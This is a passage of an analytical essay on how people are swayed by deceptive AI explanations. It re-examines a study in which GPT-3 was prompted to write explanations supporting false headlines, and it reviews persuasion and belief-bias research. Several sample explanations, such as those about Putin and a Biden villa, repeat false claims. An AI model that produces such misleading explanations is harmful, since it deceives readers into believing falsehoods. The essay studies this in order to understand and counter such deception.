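The claim that readers responded to validity depends on knowing which explanations were valid. The researchers settled their disagreements about the labels by discussion and did not report how often they had disagreed. The four deceptive explanations that they labelled valid for false headlines do not support their claim that the method determines validity "in an almost mathematical fashion".

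GPT-3's explanation for the Musk headline is that he "has offered to buy Facebook", which leaves out the part about deleting it. For "Putin Accused of Beheading Bioweapon Engineers in Ukraine", the explanation is that the government in Kyiv accused pro-Russian forces of beheading Ukrainian engineers. It doesn't include Putin among the accused or connect the engineers with bioweapons. For "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine", the explanation is that four bombs hit a highway near the village where Biden has a villa. This could be true even if the villa wasn't destroyed and someone other than Putin was responsible for the bombing.

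The remaining headline is that Michelle Obama thinks she and her husband deserve appointments to the Supreme Court. According to GPT-3, she "made that exact prediction" at a fundraiser. This explanation comes closest to restating the headline, although predicting an appointment is different from thinking one deserves it. By the papers' definition, a valid explanation "necessarily implies" the verdict, so at least three of the four labels are wrong, and the fourth is doubtful.

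Some of the seven explanations marked as invalid are hardly worse than some marked as valid. GPT-3 supported the false headline that Biden has no nuclear launch codes by writing that he "has no access to the procedures to order a nuclear strike". Strictly speaking, a president could have the codes without the procedures. But if the standard is lenient enough for the example of the highway near the villa to count as valid, this explanation should count too.

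Others are bad in ways that readers can see without using logic. One explanation supports the claim that Pfizer had confirmed that vaccinated people can "shed" spike proteins by citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccinated people who spread measles. Another supports the claim that the Biden administration begged Trump for nuclear command codes by citing the Trump campaign's complaint that Biden was hiding from his record. Counting the divorce item, which uses a quotation about Hillary Clinton, three of the seven do not address the event in the headline, while all four of the supposedly valid explanations do. The two groups differ less in whether the conclusion follows than in how closely the reasons match the headline.

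In the trivia set, Danry and colleagues label some valid explanations as invalid and some invalid ones as valid. They count the deceptive explanation about Meryl Streep's Academy Awards as valid because it repeats the false claim, but they count the explanation for the false statement that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship" as invalid, although it also repeats the claim and adds only that the letters were already in use by the First World War. They also count as invalid the argument that Waterloo does not have the most tube platforms in London because Victoria has 18, "more than Waterloo". If Victoria has more, Waterloo cannot have the most, so the argument is valid whatever the real numbers are. They accept as valid the argument that Bugatti cars are made in Italy because the company began building them in Turin in 1909, although it could have moved since.

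Errors in classifying explanations as valid or invalid usually make a real effect of validity harder to detect, because each group then contains some explanations that belong in the other. The lack of a validity effect for trivia is therefore weak evidence that people ignore logic when judging trivia. For false headlines, hardly any explanation in the valid group is valid, so it is unclear what the comparison measured instead of validity.

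### Perceived support as an alternative

One candidate is perceived support. After seeing their main results, Danry and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's scores for perceived support, which run from 0 to 1, predicted how much participants changed their ratings after a deceptive explanation. The regression, reported in the preprint, has 3,023 observations, about half of the 6,000 ratings made with an explanation, so it does seem to be limited to people who read deceptive explanations.

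As with validity, the score mattered a good deal for false headlines and hardly at all for true ones. For false headlines, the coefficient is 1.26 (p < 0.001), so an explanation scoring 0.3 higher moved participants about 0.38 points further towards believing the headline. For true headlines, the preprint gives a coefficient of −1.36, but this is again an interaction, so the slope is 1.26 − 1.36 = −0.10. That slope gives little support to the researchers' interpretation that well-supported deceptive explanations also made people doubt true headlines.

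Perceived support also predicted belief in false trivia, with a coefficient of 0.73 (p < 0.01), but the validity labels did not. GPT-4 also estimated how likely people were to believe each premise, and these estimates had no significant effect on belief in true or false headlines. According to the preprint's text, deceptive explanations were less effective against true headlines when they were longer and more effective when they were more readable, with no such pattern for false headlines. In the table, however, the coefficient for length has the opposite sign.

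These results favour the view that readers respond to perceived support rather than validity. A reader who rejects the measles explanation probably does so because measles has nothing to do with Pfizer's vaccine, and GPT-4 would give the explanation a low score for the same reason. The reader need not have noticed that the explanation fails to imply the verdict. The villa explanation also fails to imply its verdict, but it mentions the bombs, the village and the villa, and readers may well find that good enough.

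Still, the analysis has much the same weaknesses as the one it might replace. It compares the same few headlines, and its scores are a language model's estimates about readers. The prompt for each score also included the headline and the verdict, so GPT-4 may have given lower scores to reasons for outlandish headlines. In that case, the scores would partly measure how believable the headline is. People can make the same mistake, called belief bias, when they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. In the CHI paper, Danry and colleagues list an analysis of "perceived logical validity" among their methods but report no results for it, so readers see the case for validity without the rival explanation.

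### An experiment that could settle it

Danry and colleagues' earlier experiment does not answer the question, because they did not vary the validity of its explanations. To answer it, an experiment would need to randomly assign readers different explanations of the same false headline. The explanations would differ in their logic and in as little else as possible.

For the headline about Musk and Facebook, one group might read that he had offered to buy the company and promised to delete it once the deal closed. If that is true, so is the headline. A second group would read the same explanation with "halve its staff" in place of "delete it". This keeps the length, tone and subject but has the same logical gap as GPT-3's original. A third group would read about a delayed rocket launch. If readers check whether the conclusion follows, the second explanation should be clearly less persuasive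 than the first. If they go by whether the reasons sound relevant, it should do nearly as well as the first, and only the explanation about the rocket launch should fail to persuade them.

One could also separate validity from perceived support by writing valid arguments whose premises seem weak when taken one at a time. For example, one premise could be that Musk has promised to delete every company he has offered to buy this year, and the other that Facebook is one of those companies. These imply the headline only together, so a reader has to combine them to see it. A separate group of people, rather than GPT-4, could rate how much support they see in each version. It would be better not to ask the main participants this before they have rated the headline, since the question might prompt them to check the argument when they otherwise would not.

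The design would need a group that sees the same headlines with only a label and no explanation, to show whether an invalid explanation adds anything to a wrong label. It would also need true headlines with deceptive explanations that do more than deny them, and honest explanations for both true and false headlines, because readers who distrust every argument would resist deception but also lose the benefit of good advice. Above all, it would need dozens of headlines. Using both versions of each explanation would control for how believable the headline is, but some gaps in an argument are much easier to spot than others, and eleven examples are too few to average out those differences.

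## What does the elaboration likelihood model predict about AI explanations?

A reader may miss the gap in the bus-tour explanation's logic because it is hard to see or because they are not looking for one. The elaboration likelihood model is a theory from social psychology about when people examine an argument closely. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) sought to explain decades of conflicting experimental results. For example, attributing a message to an expert sometimes made it more persuasive, sometimes made it less persuasive, and sometimes had no effect.

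The model predicts that readers who care about a claim and know enough to assess it will respond mostly to the argument in an AI explanation, while other readers will respond mostly to cues. It does not predict that careful readers will reject invalid arguments, because it does not define a strong argument by its logic. The main experiment on GPT-3's explanations cannot confirm the model, since Danry and colleagues varied neither the cues nor how much the headlines mattered to participants.

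### How the model works

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want their attitudes to be correct but cannot examine every message. Suppose the Secretary of the Treasury proposes a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out what they would owe. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or opposes it because it raises taxes. The first person elaborates far more, meaning that they think carefully about the issue and relate the arguments to what they already know.

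People need both motivation and ability to elaborate. They are more motivated when the outcome affects them, when they feel responsible for the judgement, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Their ability depends on distractions, how clear the message is and what they already know. *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes research in which people with relevant information in mind used it to criticise a message they disagreed with, and hardly changed their opinions. People with less relevant information in mind relied more on what was in front of them and were more likely to change their minds.

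When elaboration is high, persuasion takes the central route. *Psychological processes underlying persuasion* explains that on this route the model draws on the older cognitive response approach, which treats a message as merely a stimulus for a person's own thoughts. If those thoughts are mostly favourable, the person moves towards the message, and if they are mostly unfavourable, the message fails or even backfires. When elaboration is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route. A cue may then work through a feeling, such as enjoying the tune in a commercial, or through a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". Without a cue, the person keeps their old attitude. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most reading probably falls between them.

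According to the model, attitudes that people form by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counterarguments better. A deceptive explanation that convinces a careful reader should therefore do more lasting damage than one that convinces a reader who is skimming. The main experiment did not test this, because participants gave their final ratings straight after the feedback.

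The same feature of a message can affect persuasion in several ways. For example, an AI explanation might come with a note that the system was right about 95% of past headlines. One reader may treat the note as an argument and use it to judge how likely the verdict is to be right. Another may treat it as a cue and accept the verdict without further thought. The note may also change how much readers think, for instance by persuading them that the explanation is worth reading, or not worth checking. Finally, it may bias their thinking, so that a reader who expects a good argument reads the bus-tour explanation charitably and overlooks the gap. The model predicts that cues work mainly when elaboration is low, and that arguments and biases work mainly when it is high. A feature is most likely to change how much readers think when they have not yet decided how closely to read.

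Whether something is an argument or a peripheral cue also depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo describe a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For an older smoker who worries about tar, the list could contain arguments and the scenery would be irrelevant. For a teenager who smokes to look tough, the scenery is the argument. A teenager who does not smoke may notice only the number of reasons, which makes the list a peripheral cue.

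The elaboration likelihood model is hard to refute because it can explain opposite results. If an expert source makes a message more persuasive, it may have acted as a peripheral cue, but if it makes the message less persuasive, it may have led people to read a weak message more carefully. To test the model properly, researchers have to vary, or at least measure, how much people think about the message and predict the result in advance.

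### The 1981 experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, ran such a test with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They told the students that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. Each student heard a speaker argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

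To vary involvement, the researchers told half of the students that the changes would take effect the following year and the other half that they would do so in ten years. They also attributed the message either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The message contained eight arguments, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, while one weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions were equally long.

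The students then rated the proposal. The averages below are in standard deviations, and higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
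| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments beat weak ones by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the expert source beat the school class by only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to 0.3 and the gap between the sources grew to 0.7. Both shifts were statistically significant, although the one for the source was barely so (F = 3.92, against a threshold of about 3.91). Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, which showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement featuring either sports celebrities or average citizens. The arguments mattered more, and the endorsers less, to students who were more involved with the product.

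The 1981 results do not show that a cue can persuade people by itself. Compared with students who heard no message, only those who heard strong arguments about next year's exam were significantly more favourable. When the exam was ten years away, students who heard weak arguments from the expert source averaged 0.43 above the no-message group, which was not a significant difference, and those who heard weak arguments from the school class averaged 0.46 below it. So part of the gap between the sources may be due to the school class putting students off. These comparisons are rough because the no-message group was small and Petty and colleagues added it about two years later.

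The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The expert description raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but strong arguments raised it more, from 4.9 to 7.6. A plausible AI explanation might likewise lead readers to think the system is competent, and that impression could then act as a cue to accept its next explanation. The students also listed the arguments they could remember. Those with more at stake remembered no more than the others, and how much students remembered was unrelated to how much they agreed. So a reader who can repeat an AI explanation has not necessarily evaluated it.

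### Predictions for AI explanations

One can apply the model to deceptive explanations by replacing strong arguments with valid explanations, weak arguments with invalid explanations, and the expert source with a note that experts have tested the AI system. The predictions then depend on whether readers who think hard notice when a conclusion does not follow from the premises. In the table, "persuasive" means that the explanation, together with any cue, adds to the effect of the label alone. The table assumes that readers do not already know that a premise is false.

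| Deceptive explanation | Little at stake | Much at stake, reader spots gaps | Much at stake, reader misses gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with expert cue | Persuasive | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Valid, no cue | Little effect | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Invalid, with expert cue | Persuasive | Little effect | Persuasive |
| Invalid, no cue | Little effect | Little effect | Persuasive |

When readers have more at stake, the cue should influence them less, but validity should influence them more only if they can spot the gaps in an argument. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, which would move careful readers from the last column to the middle one. Making people think harder without this training could backfire. Someone with little at stake might ignore the bus-tour explanation, while someone who cares about the subject might read it closely,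 find it convincing and believe the headline. Valid deceptive explanations are a problem for careful readers in both columns, because examining the logic gives them no reason to object.

The entries are extremes, and real effects would be smaller. Even when the exam was ten years away, the students in the 1981 study who heard from the school class were about half a standard deviation more favourable to the exam after strong arguments than after weak ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

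### What the main experiment can and cannot tell us

The main experiment does not provide the data to fill in this table. All of the feedback came from the same AI system through the same interface, and Danry and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to care more or less about a headline. They analysed the length and readability of the explanations, which could serve as cues, but did not vary these features.

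The comparison between headlines and trivia comes closest to testing the model. If trivia matter less to people, as the researchers suspect, the model could explain why a label alone changed minds about trivia, while explanations had an additional effect only for headlines. But headlines and trivia also differ in other ways, and the difference in results may be due to chance.

If headlines made people weigh the arguments more, the scores for perceived support should also predict belief better for headlines than for trivia. They did for false statements, but for true headlines the scores hardly predicted belief. The elaboration likelihood model doesn't explain why people would weigh arguments about false headlines but ignore those about true ones.

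People who resist their first impulse should elaborate more, so the model predicts that they will be better at rejecting invalid explanations (middle column of the table). The regression did not test this prediction, because it looked at the effect of cognitive reflection on wrong verdicts in general. The lack of a significant effect is therefore not clear evidence against the model.

An average can hide such a difference. Suppose that people one standard deviation above the mean in cognitive reflection rated false headlines 0.2 points lower than the average participant when the deceptive explanation was invalid, and 0.2 points higher when it was valid. They would then be noticeably better at telling valid explanations from invalid ones. But seven of the eleven deceptive explanations for false headlines are labeled invalid and four valid, so across all of them these people would be only about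 0.05 points below average. The regression found a difference of this size, which is equally compatible with reflective people not noticing validity at all. Adding validity to the analysis of cognitive reflection could help to distinguish these possibilities, although the doubtful labels would remain a problem.

A measure of need for cognition would have been closer to the model, because it concerns how much people like to think. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues list it among the factors they analysed, but they do not describe a questionnaire for it or mention it in the results section.

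### Strong arguments need not be logical

Petty and Cacioppo identify strong arguments by asking people to think about a message and list their thoughts. A message is strong if the thoughts "are predominantly favorable" and weak if they are predominantly unfavourable, so a strong argument need not be logically good. The explanation about the bus tour would be strong by this definition if it made readers think that Planned Parenthood does run campaigns like that, or that the mention of Raleigh sounds specific. A valid explanation could be weak if it annoyed or confused people.

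Under the elaboration likelihood model, people who think hard about a message may still reason badly. Petty and Cacioppo compare someone taking the central route to a student who has studied for an exam and relates each question to what they remember. The student's reasoning may still be illogical and the answers wrong, but they are more likely to be right than those of a student who picks "b" because "a" is seldom correct. Petty and Cacioppo also write that flaws in bad arguments become more apparent when people scrutinise a message fairly objectively. Closer reading of AI explanations should therefore help on average, but how much depends on how good readers are at finding the particular flaw.

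O'Keefe, whom *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes at length, objects that the definition of strong arguments makes the model's main prediction trivial. If strong arguments are defined as the ones that people find convincing when they think about them, then it is true by definition that they persuade people who think. If an experiment fails to find the effect, the model's defenders can always blame the choice of arguments or say that people did not really think.

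This objection is right about part of the prediction, since the definition makes it unsurprising that people who think about the arguments find strong ones more persuasive than weak ones. But the definition does not imply that students will think more about an exam because it is due next year, or that they will then pay less attention to who wrote the message. The 1981 experiment found both effects, and its results could have been different. O'Keefe's point is more damaging when someone applies the model to logical validity. A defender could call an invalid AI explanation strong if careful readers accepted it, since it evoked favourable thoughts, and weak if they rejected it. The model makes no prediction about validity until someone has found out which thoughts valid and invalid explanations evoke.

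O'Keefe also recommended judging the arguments by an independent standard, and the 2002 paper reports an attempt to do so. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, examined nine strong and nine weak arguments about the exam from Petty and Cacioppo's research. They asked critical questions about each, such as whether a rise in grades could have another explanation. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and only 3% against the strong ones. The arguments that evoked favourable thoughts were also better by the judges' standard, which gives some reason to hope that people who think about arguments will favour good reasoning.

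Other work suggests that ordinary readers may have been responding to how desirable a proposal's consequences seemed. Areni and Lutz, in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, divide argument quality into how likely the proposal is to have the claimed consequence and how desirable that consequence would be. Participants in their experiment saw a difference between strong and weak arguments only in desirability, while the judges in the 2002 study found the weak arguments worse on both counts. The 2002 paper infers that Areni and Lutz's participants had missed the flaws in the link between the exam and its supposed effects.

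Findings about exam proposals may not generalise to AI explanations. A student can reject a weak argument for an exam because it promises something unattractive, such as more anxiety, without examining whether the exam would cause it. An argument that Planned Parenthood announced "Abort-a-Palooza" does not recommend a policy, so the reader cannot reject it on those grounds. The reader has to judge whether the premises support the verdict, a kind of judgement that Areni and Lutz's participants seem to have found hard. Areni and Lutz suggest that finding weaknesses of this kind takes more motivation and ability.

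A related difference is that the model is about attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues. They say that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense, but whether an organisation made an announcement on April 2 is a question of fact. One could extend the model to beliefs about facts, but the exam experiments are weaker evidence for that extension than for the original model.

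Researchers could partly close the gap by asking a separate group to read each AI explanation carefully and write down their thoughts. This would show which invalid explanations are strong in the elaboration likelihood model's sense and which are weak. The main study could then use all four combinations of strength and validity. If careful readers accepted strong explanations whether or not they were valid, the model's prediction would be correct, and careful reading would not have protected them from bad logic.

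### Rival accounts

The heuristic-systematic model, which goes back to Chaiken (1980), also distinguishes careful thought about a message from reliance on simpler information. People interpret the simpler information using heuristics, which are rules learned from experience, such as "people tend to agree with people they like." In one of Chaiken's experiments, participants read either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable source. Highly involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the source. Less involved participants changed their opinions more when they liked the source, regardless of the number of arguments.

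Petty and colleagues object that people can count arguments without thinking about them. Chaiken's highly involved participants might have used the number of arguments as a cue, assuming that the side with more arguments is probably right. This is why the 1981 experiment kept the number constant. However, the objection fits poorly with their own theory, the elaboration likelihood model, in which cues lose influence as people become more involved. If the number of arguments was only a cue, it should have influenced the less involved participants most. Its effect on the involved participants therefore suggests that they considered the content of the arguments, though it does not show whether they noticed how good the arguments were.

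For AI explanations, the two models agree on most of the table above but differ on how cues work. If a cue works through a learned rule, it should influence only people who have learned the rule. A reader who has found that chatbots are usually right about history should readily accept a bare label on a historical claim, and should become more cautious after catching several mistakes. The elaboration likelihood model allows for such rules and also for cues that need no rule, such as a friendly tone that makes the verdict feel right.

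Alternatively, people may use a single process rather than two routes, always drawing conclusions from whatever evidence they take in. On this account, "the Carnegie Commission recommends it" and "test scores rose at other universities" are both premises. The experiment in Missouri compared a short description of the source with eight elaborated arguments, so perhaps the students with little at stake relied on the source because it took less effort. If they had heard one obvious argument and a long, complicated account of the source's qualifications, the result might have been reversed.

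The single-process account is especially attractive for factual questions. An AI system's record of correct verdicts is evidence that its next verdict will be correct, whereas a celebrity's endorsement of a razor is weak evidence that the razor is good. A reader who knows nothing about Planned Parenthood's plans might reasonably give the system's record more weight than an explanation they cannot check.

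Petty and Cacioppo accept that people can think hard about a source. For instance, someone may work out that a speaker must be honest because the speaker is arguing against their own interests. Petty and Cacioppo still count this as the peripheral route because the thinking is not about the merits of the proposal. They could defend this distinction by its consequences. Two readers may come to believe a headline equally strongly and with equal effort, one by thinking about the AI's record and the other by thinking about the argument. The model predicts that the second reader's belief will last longer and be harder to change. Without a difference of this kind, the single-process account would explain as much and be simpler.

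The single-process account predicts that whether readers notice an invalid explanation depends on how hard the flaw is to spot, as well as on how involved they are. Even an indifferent reader should notice that an explanation about a rocket launch does not support a headline about Facebook. It takes more attention to see that an offer to buy Facebook does not imply a plan to delete it, so noticing that flaw may depend more on whether the reader cares. Whichever theory is right, readers could therefore look logical in an experiment that used only glaring flaws and indifferent to logic in one that used only subtle flaws.

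### The model in recent research on AI content

In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making for Topics Requiring Expertise*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) use the elaboration likelihood model to interpret how people respond to AI-written text. They asked 30 university students, half of whom were studying chemical or environmental engineering, for their opinions on eight topics, such as banning TikTok and the health effects of long-lasting industrial chemicals. For each topic, the students read five texts by humans or AI, said whether they had changed their minds, and then were told whether humans or AI had written the texts. For four of the topics, the researchers swapped the labels, presenting AI texts as human and human texts as AI.

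Students who were more familiar with a topic were less likely to change their opinions (coefficient −0.49, p = 0.01). In interviews, students with a background in chemistry said they checked claims against what they had learned, while others found the technical topics hard to follow. Li and colleagues conclude that students without the relevant knowledge relied more on a text's conclusions than on its reasoning. They say this fits the model, because people take the central route when a topic is relevant and familiar to them.

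The researchers use the elaboration likelihood model only to discuss their results and do not test it. They did not randomly vary how much the topics mattered to students, and familiarity with a topic could make people resist persuasion for other reasons, such as having already defended an opinion in public. They also checked all the texts for accuracy and kept only those that a panel rated highly, so careful readers had no weak arguments to reject. Students who were familiar with a topic and kept their opinions may have evaluated the texts well or ignored them.

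The swapped sources do not cleanly test the effect of cues either. Each topic appeared only with correct sources or only with swapped ones, so comparing the two means comparing different topics. The main experiment's comparison of valid and invalid explanations has the same weakness. The direction of the effect is also unclear. According to the text, students were less likely to change their opinions when the sources were swapped, with a coefficient of −0.81, but the coefficient in the table is positive.

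Li and colleagues also report that students changed their opinions less on technical topics, because they could not follow the arguments and stuck with their first impressions. But whether a topic was technical is not among the significant predictors in their regression. They also worry that people without expertise are easily swayed by anything that looks scientific. The elaboration likelihood model is compatible with both claims, since someone who cannot assess an argument may follow a cue if there is one and otherwise keep their old opinion. To find out which happens with AI explanations, researchers would have to give people without expertise the same flawed argument with and without the scientific appearance.

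## How well do people tell valid arguments from invalid ones?

A reader who examines an AI explanation closely still has to notice when its conclusion does not follow, and most people are only moderately good at this. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) showed online participants a valid and an invalid syllogism side by side. Participants were right about 64% of the time when asked to pick the valid one and about 60% of the time when asked to pick the invalid one. Guessing would have given 50%.

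A syllogism is an argument about three categories, with two premises and a conclusion. These syllogisms were abstract, so participants had no opinion on whether the conclusions were true. People do have opinions about headlines, and reasoning research has long found that such opinions affect how they judge an argument.

### The belief-bias experiments

The standard demonstration comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Students at Plymouth Polytechnic read passages of about 80 words, written like articles on current affairs, each with two premises in it. The researchers told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and asked whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Half of the arguments were valid, and half of the conclusions were believable. One set of premises and conclusions looks like this,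 with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive":

| | Believable conclusion: some addictive things are not cigarettes | Unbelievable conclusion: some cigarettes are not addictive |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. |

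If no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are, then those cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes, so the believable conclusion follows. The conclusion is true in the real world, but it does not follow from the other premises, because they allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
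|---|---|---|---|
| Believable, valid | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Believable, invalid | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Unbelievable, valid | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Unbelievable, invalid | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Belief bias was large in all three experiments, but validity also affected which arguments the students accepted. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments 38 to 49 percentage points more often than invalid ones. When it was believable, the difference was between 0 and 24 points. This interaction between logic and belief was significant in the first two experiments and just missed significance in the third (p = 0.067).

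Belief bias also persisted despite several controls. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without the surrounding passage and did no better. In the third, the instructions stressed twice that students should answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed.

Evans and colleagues considered three explanations for the interaction. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree (selective scrutiny). They may misunderstand what "necessarily" means and accept a believable conclusion that the premises merely allow. For example, a reader who finds it plausible that Newsmax plans to expand might accept the argument that it will do so because it supports Trump, since nothing in the argument rules out an expansion. Or the materials may be responsible, since a separate group had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point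 scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

Recordings of students thinking aloud are evidence against selective scrutiny. If people examined the premises only when they disliked the conclusion, many more of them should have talked about the conclusion alone when it was believable. The figures were 43% for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones, too small a difference to explain the interaction. The recordings could not show which of the other two explanations was correct. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, still treat selective scrutiny and misunderstood necessity as the two main explanations.

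Students mentioned a premise before the conclusion in only about a quarter of the recordings. The students who did so were less biased, but they still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions. GPT-3's explanations gave the verdict before the reasons, which is unlikely to encourage readers to start from the premises.

### Discernment or readiness to accept?

The interaction seems to show that people reason better about conclusions they do not believe. Dube, Rotello and Heit disputed this in 2010, arguing that the interaction comes from how researchers had measured reasoning. They instead used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes".

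Suppose that every argument gives a reader an impression of strength, and that the reader accepts the argument if the impression exceeds some threshold. Valid arguments make a stronger impression on average, but some invalid ones seem stronger than some valid ones. Discernment is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

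Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Lowering the threshold makes a reader accept more of both valid and invalid arguments but leaves d′ unchanged.

The choice of measure matters in one of Dube and colleagues' own experiments, which Rotello and Heit (2014) use as an example in *The neural correlates of belief bias*. Participants accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68% and 32% when it was not. Subtracting the percentages gives 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, so people seem to reason noticeably better about the latter. But the d′ values are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.94, because the same difference in strength produces a smaller difference in percentages near the top of the scale.

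Dube and colleagues asked participants how confident they were and found that acceptance of valid arguments rises along a curve, rather than a straight line, as people become readier to accept invalid ones. Subtracting the percentage of invalid arguments accepted from the percentage of valid ones accepted assumes a straight line. In 2011, Klauer and Kellen argued that the line is straight for yes-or-no answers, which most earlier studies had used, and that belief bias is more than a readiness to accept arguments. Dube and colleagues then defended their position in a reply.

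The 1983 results still fit the older view under the new measure. In the second experiment, d′ is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, and in the third it is 0.90 and 1.63. However, these values are calculated from averages over small groups, and Trippas and colleagues warn that averaging over people and arguments can distort such estimates.

To avoid this, they analysed the individual answers of 993 people in 22 later studies. Discernment was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the evidence for practically no difference was about seven times as strong as the evidence for some difference. Someone with a discernment of 0.65 and no bias towards calling arguments valid or invalid would classify about 63% of them correctly.

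In the largest of the 22 studies, the average of zero seems to hide opposite effects. In that study, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the main experiment on AI explanations used too. Those who answered at least one of its three questions correctly had a discernment of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. Those who got none right had 0.55 and 0.49. So reflective people seem to check arguments more carefully when they find the conclusion unbelievable. The main experiment's analysis of reflection left out validity, so it could not have detected this pattern.

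The way arguments are presented also affects how well people judge validity. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants chose which of two syllogisms was valid, and belief bias disappeared when both were visible. When they saw only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Someone reading an AI explanation normally sees only one argument, which is closer to the second arrangement.

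Even if believability doesn't affect discernment, it is unclear what it does affect. Readers might demand less of an argument for something they already believe, or the argument might seem stronger to them. Trippas and colleagues point out that the basic model cannot distinguish a lower threshold from an equal boost to how strong valid and invalid arguments seem. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* describes two experiments designed to separate these possibilities, and Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) favor the threshold explanation in *Belief bias is response bias*. Either change makes people accept more invalid arguments for conclusions they find plausible.

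### Does belief bias explain the headline results?

In the main experiment, deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, but only for false headlines. Belief bias plausibly explains this difference. Participants tended to doubt the false headlines, so they had a reason to check the logic of an explanation that called one true. They were much less sure about the true headlines, so they had less reason to object when an explanation called one false.

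The older view, that people judge logic better when they disbelieve the conclusion, also implies that the validity of honest explanations should matter least when participants already agreed with the verdict and most when they disagreed. The table below shows belief in the verdict on a scale from 1 to 5, taken from the estimated ratings before feedback and reversed when the verdict is "false". The last column shows how many points further valid explanations moved ratings towards the verdict than invalid ones did, based on the likelier reading of Danry and colleagues' regression. The other reading halves these numbers but keeps the pattern.

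| Explanation | Verdict | Belief in the verdict beforehand | Advantage of valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, false headline | False | about 4.0 | 0.24 |
| Honest, true headline | True | about 3.3 | −0.04 |
| Deceptive, true headline | False | about 2.7 | −0.04 |
| Deceptive, false headline | True | about 2.0 | 0.46 |

The last row fits the prediction, since the effect is largest where participants most doubted the verdict, but the other rows do not. The second-largest effect is for the verdict participants found most believable, where they should have been least critical and their belief had little room to change. For true headlines, participants leaned slightly against the deceptive verdict, so validity should have mattered somewhat, but it made no difference.

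Dube and colleagues' view does not explain this result either. If believability changes only how readily people accept an explanation, they should be equally good at spotting invalid explanations of true and false headlines. Validity should then have the largest effect near the middle of the scale, where ratings can move in either direction. Ratings of true headlines were closer to the middle, but they showed no effect of validity.

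Validity therefore seems to matter when the headline is false, whichever verdict the explanation defends. Neither account of belief bias predicts this, but it could result from differences between the eleven false headlines or from the doubtful validity labels. The two tasks also differ. Evans and colleagues' students had to set their beliefs aside and judge whether a conclusion followed. Participants in the headline experiment had to say whether they believed the conclusion, so they could reasonably use what they already knew.

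### Noticing a flaw without working it out

Readers may sense bad logic without being able to say what is wrong. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* measured how long people inspected the parts of an argument, and interpreted the results as a sign that people notice conflicts between logic and belief and then need time to resolve them. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, likewise found that their 157 participants took longer and made more mistakes when validity and believability conflicted.

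The mistakes are weak evidence for such an awareness. Rotello and Heit show by simple algebra that accuracy must be lower on conflicting problems whenever people accept more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. Let V and I be the shares of valid and invalid arguments that people accept. When logic and belief agree, accuracy is the average of V(believable) and 1 − I(unbelievable). When they conflict, it is the average of V(unbelievable) and 1 − I(believable). The first average is larger exactly when

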